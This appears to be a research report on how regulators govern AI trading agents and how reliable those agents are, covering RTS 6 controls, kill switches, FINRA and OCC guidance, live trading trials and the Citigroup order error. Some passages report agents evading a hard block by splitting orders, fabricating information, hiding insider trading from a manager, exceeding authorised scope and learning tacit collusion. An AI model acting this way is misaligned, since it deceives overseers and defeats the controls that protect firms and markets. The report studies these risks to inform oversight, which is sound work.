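ESMA expects the trading, risk and compliance functions to set these controls together, with support from IT. Traders bring knowledge of the market, risk staff bring the firm's overall limits, and compliance staff bring the legal constraints. Firms must have hard blocks, which correspond to the hard limits described earlier. A trader may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the figures behind it. Risk and compliance should take part in any change to those figures.

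RTS 6 allows a temporary exception, in exceptional circumstances, for a particular order that a control has blocked but the firm still wants to send. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it. If a throttle stops a strategy, the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. People make both decisions, after something has gone wrong or appears to have.

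ESMA also wants the blocks to catch evasion. Suppose the bank sets a hard block at 250 futures and an execution algorithm sells the 224-contract hedge in slices of 22. Each slice passes. If a fault makes the algorithm repeat itself, 20 slices come to 440 contracts, nearly twice the intended hedge, and a control that checks only single orders will not stop them. Firms should therefore also compare the running total with the original order. This control would stop the eleventh slice, which would take the total to 242. The same check would apply to an agent that found it could get a blocked order through by splitting it.

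Traders can keep the right to override soft blocks, which are optional for firms but strongly recommended by ESMA. ESMA suggests requiring traders to take an active step first, such as entering the order again. The bank in the earlier example is stricter than ESMA asks, because it sends a breach of its EUR 90 million soft limit to a risk manager.

### Watching the agent and stopping it

Under RTS 6, two parties monitor algorithmic trading in real time: the trader in charge of the algorithm, and the risk function or another independent control function that does not report to that trader. Software can raise the alerts, which must come within five seconds of the event, but the trader still has to be there to receive them. Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, at which nobody has to be watching, is therefore hard to reconcile with the EU rules for any agent that sets part of an order.

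RTS 6 also requires firms to have kill functionality, which lets them "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure" any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. Compliance staff need either direct access to it or constant contact with someone who has it. The regulation does not require a person to trigger it, so a firm can also let software do so when losses or message rates pass a threshold.

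If the algorithm comes from a supplier, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or end the algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent or help. A firm whose agent runs on a language model in another company's data centre therefore needs a way, in its own systems, to cut the agent off from the market.

In the United States, FINRA Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The broker must put registered principals, who have qualified to supervise, in charge of its lines of business, and they review its transactions. The rule allows them to choose which transactions to review based on risk instead of reviewing every one.

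FINRA applied the rule to AI in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. It describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they cover an agent as they would any other tool. FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority that the user meant to give them, or reason in steps too complicated to trace. It suggests only that firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new supervisory questions, such as where to keep a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. FINRA also expects firms to use generative AI within the supervisory system itself, in which case their procedures may need to cover the model's reliability.

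### Certifying the controls each year

Regulators also assign responsibility for checking these arrangements. Every year, EU firms must assess and validate their algorithms, approval process and compliance with Article 17. The risk function has primary responsibility for this self-assessment, internal audit reviews it where the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and expects national regulators to look at how the self-assessment deals with AI. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply.

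The certificate is only as reliable as the firm's understanding of its algorithms. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and to stay in contact with people who know them in detail. ESMA infers that algorithms "should be explainable" and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This standard is hard to meet with a language model, which can give a fluent explanation of a trade that does not match how it reached the decision.

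Firms already have trouble overseeing conventional algorithms. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of controls at ten proprietary trading firms. It found good practice, but also self-assessments that lacked detail and compliance staff without the technical knowledge to challenge the people who build the algorithms. Ten firms are too few to represent the market, but algorithmic trading is their core business, and agents will make both self-assessment and compliance oversight harder.

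### Model risk guidance for banks

Since 2011, American banks had followed a guidance letter known as SR 11-7, which told them how to test and govern the models behind their decisions. The three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should decide what controls such systems need through their general risk management.

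The guidance excludes AI agents but can still cover the models they use. It applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as a model that estimates the probability that the bond's issuer will default. It also covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It does not cover the arithmetic of the futures hedge, which is too simple, or an agent that reads the news and decides what to feed into the default model. However, the regulators say that even a sound model carries high risk if someone misapplies it. A bank whose agent runs the default model on a type of bond the model was not built for therefore has a model risk problem, even though no guidance covers how to validate the agent.

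Examiners cannot enforce the guidance either. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has told them that they may consider expanding their use of agentic AI for "material financial decisions" as long as they govern it appropriately, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

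On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners to use in supervising AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework covers banks' market activities and risk management as well as customer service and credit. Examiners may consider how serious and reversible an agent's actions are, how much autonomy it has and what permissions it holds. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

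Under the framework, a human reviewer may also need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt an action, and a high volume of approvals can undermine the review. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, an approval that amounts to clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight. This goes further than ESMA's briefing, which establishes that having an approver does not change a trade's legal category but gives little guidance on how carefully the approver should review the trade.

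The OCC says the framework creates no new requirements. The framework is for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, so examiners will not apply it to hedge funds or independent proprietary traders.

### Who answers for an agent's trade

A regulated firm is responsible for its AI agent's trades, as it is for trades made by any other system. When a firm uses a supplier's algorithm, ESMA holds the firm "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. A contract can require the supplier to test the software or provide records, and may let the firm recover some losses, but the firm remains responsible to the regulator.

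A second firm can also be responsible. If a hedge fund's agent generates an order and a broker executes it, ESMA treats the broker as trading algorithmically. A firm that gives clients electronic access to a venue through its own systems must apply its own controls to their orders and keep sole authority over the settings. If the fund trades through such access, nobody at the fund can change those controls on its agent's orders.

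In EU transaction reports, firms must already identify the person or computer algorithm within the firm that was responsible for each investment decision. The firm remains liable for the trade even when it reports that an algorithm made the decision.

The UK also makes individuals answerable. If a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area of responsibility, the regulators can act against that manager personally, provided they can show that he failed to take the steps a person in his position could reasonably be expected to take. They can do so even if he did not approve the agent's trades or know about them. For an agent, reasonable steps would plausibly include asking who tested it, what its limits are and who can switch it off.

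In its April 2026 study, the AFM, the Dutch regulator, proposed that every agent able to submit, modify, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", which must be a natural or legal person. If one of these agents creates another, the new agent should inherit its regulatory status. The AFM had in mind future markets where agents trade with one another, where several parties share control of an agent or where an agent's owner is hard to trace.

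For an agent inside a bank, the proposal would change little, since the bank already answers for it. Because a legal person would qualify, the bank could name itself, and the regulator would then know whom to fine but not who makes the decisions. A firm that wanted to identify the decision-maker would have to name an individual for each agent voluntarily. The rule on sub-agents adds more, because if a hedging agent starts three helpers to work on different contracts, nobody can claim that the helpers are new software with no owner or that each has a new set of limits.

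The AFM also raised the possibility that a shared system where agents for many buyers and sellers bargain with one another could count as a trading venue under MiFID II and need authorisation. That question would not arise for the Treasury trade between BNY's and Microsoft's agents, which involved two parties, but it might for a bank in the EU that let dozens of clients' agents deal with each other through its control layer.

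### What needs a person and what a firm may automate

The table sorts the main decisions by who must make them. "Firm" means the firm must control the matter but may let software carry it out.

| Decision | Who must make it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy an algorithm or substantially update it | A person whom senior management designates | RTS 6 |
| Send an order that a pre-trade control has blocked | A designated individual, after the risk function verifies it | RTS 6 |
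| Restart a strategy that a throttle has stopped | A designated member of staff | RTS 6 |
| Monitor the algorithm in real time | The trader in charge and an independent control function, with automated alerts | RTS 6 |
| Approve the yearly review of controls | Senior management in the EU; the chief executive certifies in the US | RTS 6; SEC Rule 15c3-5 |
| Supervise a line of brokerage business | A registered principal | FINRA Rule 3110 |
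| Check each order against limits | Firm | RTS 6; SEC Rule 15c3-5 |
| Cancel all open orders in an emergency | Firm | RTS 6 |
| Choose what to trade, when and at what price | Open, within the controls above | None requires a person |
| Approve each order before it goes out | Open | None requires it |
| Confirm, reconcile and settle a trade | Open under these rules | MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading excludes post-trade processing |

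The rules require people to be involved when an algorithm is introduced, at its annual review and when a control has tripped. At other times, a firm may let an agent choose and send orders without approval, provided that the checks work and the right people are watching. Firms have so far been cautious and had a person sign off each transaction, but this is mostly their own choice.

Firms still have duties in the open rows. Banks' general internal control obligations apply to settlement and payments, and the OCC's examiners may look closely at payment agents. But none of the rules on algorithmic trading stops a firm from letting one agent both propose a trade and reconcile it, so the firm has to prevent that through its own segregation of duties.

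### Do agents need rules of their own?

The case for relying on existing rules is that they attach duties to firms and activities and seldom depend on the technology. ESMA's one-parameter test covers almost any agent that helps to shape an order, though it was not designed for language models. Regulators can also question firms closely without new powers. By October 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they approve and audit the agents' actions and how they would shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Detailed rules might also become outdated quickly. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC calls its own framework a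 "living document".

US bank regulators are relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, instead of writing rules for AI, Reuters reported in June in *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, carried by CNA. This approach has a gap, because the same agencies had removed agents from their model risk guidance two months earlier. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The OCC's November framework only partly answers that complaint, because it is non-binding and covers only the banks that the OCC supervises.

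RTS 6 assumes that a firm can test an algorithm, have a named person authorise it and then run what it tested. But an AI agent may act differently if the same request is worded differently, so the person who authorises it is approving a range of possible behaviour. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 sets how many trials a firm should run or how many errors it may accept before that approval is reasonable. ESMA acknowledges that neither text specifically addresses AI.

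The existing rules on accountability are close to sufficient. A regulated firm cannot escape responsibility by blaming its agent or its supplier, and in the UK a senior manager cannot easily do so either. The AFM's call for clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale is most persuasive for agents that operate across several firms or outside regulated firms. The rules are much weaker on how much evidence a firm needs before it delegates to an agent, and on agents that only advise or that work after the trade.

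American regulators may yet address the first of those weaknesses. In April, the OCC promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, would come "in the near future". The FDIC has separately asked how it should examine banks' technology and how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Until regulators set a standard, the person who authorises an agent has to decide how much testing is enough.

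## How reliable are AI agents at analysing, recommending and trading?

AI agents can do much of a trading firm's analysis if somebody checks their work. They have not shown that they can choose good trades. One of the most careful tests of 2026 found their choices no better than chance, and most agents in public live trials have lost money.

A firm also needs agents to obey their mandates, and this is separate from their skill. An agent can trade badly while staying within every limit, or profit from information it has no right to use.

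### Analysis

Analysis is the easiest step to test because many of its questions have known answers. *Introductory Quantitative Trading*, a benchmark from the vendor AfterQuery, has a model write a backtester for three strategies of increasing difficulty and compares its output with that of a correct program. One possible error is to ignore liquidity. If a simulated order buys all 500 shares on offer at the best price, the next order must pay more, and a backtester that misses this understates the strategy's trading costs. AfterQuery also records whether any of three attempts succeeds, but the first attempt should matter more to a desk, because the desk usually has no correct program to show which attempt is right.

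A trader at Optiver, a proprietary trading firm, gave language models the firm's intern exam and a mock assessment for traders with six months' experience. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes the models as surprisingly good at basics such as pricing simple scenarios and reasoning through rules. But traders often have neither a clearly stated question nor the right data, both of which an exam provides.

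Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows that a small timing error can make a losing trading rule look profitable. The test applied a simple rule to US shares in 2026: buy for a day after a headline reports strong earnings or a better outlook, and sell short after a bad one. The rule appeared to earn 32 basis points per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when they were matched by publication time and trades were made at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version used before anyone could have read them. An agent that writes backtests can make this mistake in one line of code.

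Software can catch many cases in which information from the future leaks to an agent. Wang replayed the agents' recorded answers on copies of the market data in which every price and headline after a chosen day was random. If anything an agent saw up to that day changed, future information had reached it. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, provided the chosen days were ones on which the agents made decisions. With days fixed in advance, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

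Agents also invent facts. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents that their own company ran for customers in cryptocurrency markets. The first fleet fabricated information in 13.3 per cent of trades at the start and 6.1 per cent three weeks later. Some agents in the second fleet reported income from funding payments, although the simulated venue paid none. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* reports that Man Group has found a subtler error, which it calls drift, where the AI describes one research idea and then codes a slightly different one.

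The time savings can still be large. Balyasny says one of its agents cut a macroeconomic analysis from two days to about 30 minutes, Republic World reports. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and some of the time saved has to be spent checking the agent's work.

### Recommendations

Recommendations are harder to test because a language model may have memorised what happened in the test period from its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero in that sample.

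The McCombs School of Business commentary describes a student group whose strategy "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly but failed when the class tested it on a period after the model's training cutoff. In their research review, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) note that hiding company names does not fully solve the problem.

In the main test, Wang ran six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a total of 91 times. Each agent could trade shares in 56 large US companies once a week in one of three markets: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, or the rising market of January to November 2026. The agents saw headlines only after publication and paid realistic trading costs. Wang tested the periods with both real and disguised company names. All six models had finished training after 2022,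 so any memory of the two older periods should have helped them.

Wang then split each return into parts:

return above cash = alpha + (beta × the market's return above cash) + the effect of investment styles.

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. Alpha is the return left after accounting for beta and investment styles, such as a preference for growth companies or recent winners. It is the only part of the return that might reflect skill in choosing shares. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.7 to 0.1.

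An agent can look skilful in a falling market by holding cash. In 2022, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.4 per cent on average, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index lost 18.6 per cent. But the agents' average beta, which measures how strongly their returns moved with the market, was 0.46. An investor with 46 per cent of her money in the index fund and the rest in cash would have lost about 8.6 per cent.

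Wang also compared the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with random choices from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill should average the 50th percentile of those choices, and these agents averaged the 54th. The shares they sold beat the index by 0.32 per cent over the next five trading days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

The agents' stated reasons were not much help either. The five models that traded actively all preferred shares with good news. But when Wang withheld the headlines from two of the models, or swapped in another company's, their returns did not measurably worsen. A recommendation can therefore read well and cite relevant news that did not improve it.

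Wang's models were small or mid-sized, but Barton and colleagues found no sign that stronger models do better. They replayed 416 situations from their second fleet with three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5. The quality of the models' decisions was statistically indistinguishable, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. When the researchers removed the option of not trading and put each situation to each model three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 per cent of situations, and the other two did so in roughly 90 to 95 per cent.

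However, Zhu and Cai cite a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which a GPT model's classifications of headlines published after its training cutoff helped predict later price moves, especially for smaller companies and bad news. The effect weakened as more investors used the technology. Wang tested only very large companies, where such an advantage is least likely to persist.

Models may also do better on narrower questions. In a benchmark run by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. That was the best result so far among the ten models tested, so a firm choosing a model in advance should expect lower accuracy. A correct forecast may also earn nothing if the share price already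 reflects it.

Zhu and Cai reviewed public research through August 2026 and found no general AI method shown to earn lasting profits above the market after accounting for costs and risk. They add that private firms may have better evidence that they do not publish.

### Live trading trials

Live trials avoid the memory problem because the models can't have seen the results in training. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money. When the season ended on 3 November 2025, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four had lost between 42 and 59 per cent.

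Nof1 then had eight models trade US technology shares in four contests. Grok 4.20 made money in all four and gained 12 per cent on average, Nof1's founder said in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Business Standard reported that only six of the 32 results were profitable, so the other seven models had two between them.

The two fleets that Barton and colleagues studied were much larger. In the first, agents all running the same Qwen model traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies bought mostly for amusement or speculation) through 3,505 customer-funded accounts. The second fleet traded perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, mostly with simulated money.

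| Trial | Market and dates | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Cryptocurrencies, October to November 2025 | $10,000 for each of six models | Two models made money; the group lost 29.5 per cent |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | US technology shares, two weeks ending by early December 2025 | $10,000 per model in each of four contests | Six of 32 results profitable; about a third of the money lost |
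| Barton and colleagues, first fleet | Memecoins, February to March 2026 | Customers' own cryptocurrency | 16.2 per cent of accounts profitable |
| Barton and colleagues, second fleet | Perpetual futures, June to August 2026 | Mostly simulated, some real | 15 per cent of agents ahead in the final week, against 53 per cent of a sample of retail traders |

Costs explain some of the losses. The first fleet paid 2.3 per cent on every swap, so an agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would have lost half of it even if prices had not moved. But the second fleet, which lost $217,000, would still have lost $148,000 without fees. Its trades were simulated and left out some of the costs of real trading, so its results probably understate the losses that real trades would have made.

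The second fleet's agents were poor at choosing the size of a trade. They typically borrowed to hold positions worth five times the money they put up, however volatile the market was. In the calmest sixth of positions, an ordinary hourly price move was 0.31 per cent, which would gain or lose them about 1.5 per cent of that money. In the most volatile sixth, it was 1.75 per cent, which would gain or lose them almost 9 per cent.

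The agents were also poor at deciding when to close positions. About 43 per cent of positions were up at least 3 per cent at some point within 24 hours, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. A fixed rule that closed each position at a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain would have added 39 basis points per position, though the fleet would still not have made a profit. Barton and colleagues work for the company that runs the agents, so the losses they report are more believable than a profit would have been.

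Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Inside the Trading Loop*. Their simulated account gained 34.5 per cent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, against 14.4 per cent for an S&P 500 fund, although it had a larger fall in that period. But the account ran on deterministic fallbacks, fixed rules that stood in for the language models. The result is therefore evidence for those rules over less than six months, and provides little evidence about the agents.

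None of these trials isolates the narrower job of carrying out an order that somebody else has chosen. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, found that most evidence on agents doing this comes from backtests, replays and dry runs. A firm can measure it directly. If the futures in the earlier bond trade stood at 117.50 when the trader decided to hedge, and an agent sold all 224 at an average of 117.48, the shortfall at EUR 1,000 per point would be

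0.02 × EUR 1,000 × 224 = EUR 4,480.

The desk can compare that figure with its existing execution algorithm's results on similar orders, without having to judge whether the agent can forecast anything.

### Why a short trial says little about skill

Luck can easily hide or imitate skill over a few weeks. In Wang's test, a year of daily returns left a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points on an agent's alpha. An alpha usually has to be about twice its standard error before statisticians treat it as more than chance, so only an edge of about 14 per cent a year would stand out. The error shrinks with the square root of the trial's length. An agent with a genuine edge of 3 per cent a year would therefore need about

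(7.2 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 23 years

to demonstrate it. Alpha Arena's share-trading contests lasted two weeks.

An agent's skill is even harder to judge when it trades only a few similar assets. Technology shares tend to rise and fall together, so ten trades in them may amount to one bet on the sector. Grok's four contest wins seem to have come in the same fortnight, so one correct bet could have produced all four.

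An agent can also do well in a trial because its habits happen to suit the market at the time. Wang's agents kept about half their money in cash, which helped in 2022 and hurt in 2026. In 2020 they had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14 per cent at its low. They would have looked prudent in a trial that stopped at the low, but by the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42 per cent in shares.

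A model that wins a trading contest may have been lucky. If eight models had no skill and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 99.6 per cent of the time. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. OpenAI's model came last in Alpha Arena's first season, and its successor came second in the next. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

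Many academic tests have more basic faults. Of the 80 studies of trading agents that *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined most closely, only 47 reported transaction costs and only 50 kept the training period before the test period.

Because of these weaknesses, the losses do not prove that agents can never trade well. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a leading hedge fund, with its research and better execution. Watching one account for longer would teach a firm less than replaying many markets, repeating each run and comparing each decision with random alternatives.

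### Do agents keep to their mandates?

Agents can follow a simple written rule. Wang told an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 per cent in cash when markets were uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. The share of its money in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The agent took less risk but did not get better at choosing shares. However, a risk manager would want to know how often the agent broke the rule, which is stronger evidence than an average change in holdings.

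Rules can also conflict. Barton and colleagues' customers set sliders for things such as trading frequency and risk, and described their strategy in ordinary language. The engineers had built the two fleets' systems differently, so agents in the first generally followed the sliders, while those in the second often followed the written strategy over the frequency slider. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. A desk that withdraws an instruction therefore has to remove it from the agent's stored notes too.

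Asking an agent to think about risk may not restrain it. Barton and colleagues required some of their agents to state, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the venue forcibly closed it. These agents chose the same position size as before, and the venue forcibly closed 5.8 per cent of their positions, compared with 1.2 per cent for agents that did not have to state this. The researchers concluded that the limit should be built into the order system.

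Models can also respond differently to the same instructions. In one Alpha Arena contest, Grok 4.20 traded 158 times and Qwen 1,418 times with the same prompt. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* also describes models as sensitive to small changes in wording. A mandate written for one model therefore needs retesting with another.

An older experiment raised the possibility that an agent might break a rule and hide it. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger and traded on it, although management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading. It then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues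 (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, found that a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, also concealed insider trading in a version of this scenario.

The experimenters designed the scenario to tempt the model, so it does not measure how often an agent on a real desk would do the same. The result still shows that a manager cannot rely on an agent's own account of why it traded. Access controls protect better, because an agent that never sees the merger team's files cannot trade on them.

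Newer and more capable models have not removed the problem. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Neither report is about trading or gives a rate of breaches that a trading firm could use, but they are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will stay within its authorised scope more reliably.

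### Do agents trade alike, or collude?

Agents that each obey their mandates can still cause harm collectively. Aldridge and colleagues warn that correlated behaviour among agents could destabilise markets, and Barton and colleagues recorded an example of such behaviour. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in their first fleet bought the same memecoin within an hour. The accounts' holdings also grew more alike over the three weeks. All the accounts used the same model, but they also shared a design and could choose from only 12 coins, so the model may not have been the main cause. The fleet's similarity is compatible with the erratic choices in the replay tests, because agents can differ on individual trades and still share a tendency to buy assets whose prices are rising.

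Collusion differs from crowding because traders who collude trade less to protect a shared profit. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at EUR 100 is worth EUR 109, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by EUR 1. If they compete, each does best to buy 3,000 shares, which raises the price to EUR 106 and earns each of them EUR 9,000. If each buys only 2,250, the price rises to EUR 104.50 and each earns EUR 10,125. Either could then earn more by secretly buying extra, so the collusion lasts only if something discourages them from doing so.

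Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple trading programs could learn this restraint in a simulated market without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the profit from each action, usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries others.

The programs came to trade cautiously in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, they learned to hold back, but to trade aggressively after a price move that suggested a rival had done so. The threat of lower profits from this retaliation kept them cautious. When there was more noise, aggressive trading sometimes lost money through bad luck. The programs then lowered their estimate of its value and rarely tried it again, so they all traded cautiously without any threat.

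These programs were not language models and had no information about markets except the profits they had recorded over many simulated rounds, so the results do not establish that agents built on language models would collude on a real exchange. The results do show that a compliance team could search every message between agents and still miss collusion, because the evidence would be in the trades.

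### What the evidence supports delegating

Firms can delegate analysis to an agent when a person or a separate program can check the result with reasonable effort. In the bond trade, an agent could collect recent prices, read the bond's terms and calculate that a basis point costs EUR 11,180. Ordinary software can repeat the calculation, and a person can compare the terms with the prospectus. An estimate that nobody can check for months is poorly suited to delegation, even if the agent can produce it quickly.

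The evidence supports letting agents suggest trades, but not treating their suggestions as a source of profit. An agent might find recent sales that support a bid of 99.40 for the bond, and the trader can use them. An agent's confident tone or several reasons would not justify a higher bid. The desk should assume that any edge it has comes from the firm's own data, models and traders until tests in its own market show otherwise.

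The case for delegating trading is strongest where the task needs little forecasting. Bidding for the bond requires a judgement about what it is worth, and public trials give no reason to leave that to an agent. The 224-contract hedge follows from arithmetic, so an agent selling those contracts mainly has to follow instructions by using the right future, stopping at the right number and keeping trading costs low. The firm can enforce the first two with hard limits and measure the trading costs after every order.

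Zhu and Cai argue that controls should match an agent's authority, so an agent that can send orders needs limits it cannot change, even if its forecasts are excellent. Better benchmark results might justify asking an agent for more suggestions, but they are not evidence that it will stay within a EUR 100 million limit.

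## Does requiring human approval prevent bad trades?

Human approval stops some bad trades and lets many others through. In one recent experiment, reviewers approved between 24 and 55 per cent of an AI agent's harmful proposals, depending on what the screen showed them. Reviewers are more useful if hard limits deal with errors of size and price, and they review only the few decisions that limits cannot settle.

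### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the hedging agent in the bond trade needs a human reviewer's approval before it sells futures. It misreads the bond's duration as 5.4 instead of 4.5, calculates that a one-basis-point rise in yield would cost EUR 13,419 and proposes selling 268 contracts, 44 too many. The reviewer's screen shows the agent's calculation, and the arithmetic is correct. She will find the mistake only if she looks up the duration in the bank's own records.

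To do that, she needs information that did not come from the agent, enough time to look at it, the skill to recognise that 268 contracts is too many for this bond, and the freedom to refuse. If the bank already owns the bond, it loses EUR 11,180 for every basis point that yields rise while she checks. If the head of the desk blames her for late hedges, she will soon learn to approve them without checking properly. Without these conditions, requiring her approval creates a record but does little to protect the bank.

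### Citigroup's US$444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm accidentally created orders to sell US$444 billion of European shares. The trader had meant to sell US$58 million to hedge part of a client's trade in index futures (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

The trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. At about US$7,684 a unit, the basket was more than 7,600 times too big. The trader checked its value, but a price feed was down, so the software multiplied the units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

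At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One of the soft limits applied to baskets above US$100 million, so it covered this mistake, but its message did not give the basket's value, again because market data was missing. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

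| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | None | US$444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | US$248bn | US$196bn |
| Trader sees the total and confirms it | None | US$196bn |
| Trading system rejects orders with missing data or in closed markets | US$7bn | US$189bn |
| Trading system suspends orders during execution | US$163bn | About US$25bn |

The FCA's figures do not sum exactly. An execution algorithm was spreading the orders over the day, which further limited the damage. Citigroup had sold US$1.4 billion of shares by 09:10, when the trader cancelled the basket. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost US$48 million.

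Two monitoring teams also failed to catch the mistake in time. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other had software that filtered out most of the alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the error without them, after opening a risk screen that showed a rapidly growing short position of US$800 million instead of a long position of US$1.075 billion.

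The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33,880,000. Both fines include a 30 per cent discount for settling.

### Warnings and blocks

Unlike a hard block, a warning protects a firm only if somebody reads it, understands it and is willing to stop. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 alerts in the pop-up came from hard blocks, which stopped more than half of the basket by value. The other 646 were warnings, and one click dismissed them all.

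But a hard block stops a mistake only if someone anticipated it and chose a suitable threshold. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a total value since 2013. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped every order in the incident. London blocked orders in any single share only above US$2 billion. Within days of the incident, the firm cut that limit to US$250 million, and it then added a US$4 billion block on whole baskets.

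No sensible set of blocks can catch every error. If a client wants to sell EUR 2.5 million of a bond and an agent prepares to buy EUR 25 million, the order may be well within the desk's limits. Someone who reads the client's message will see the mistake at once, so human approval is useful even when the firm has set its limits properly.

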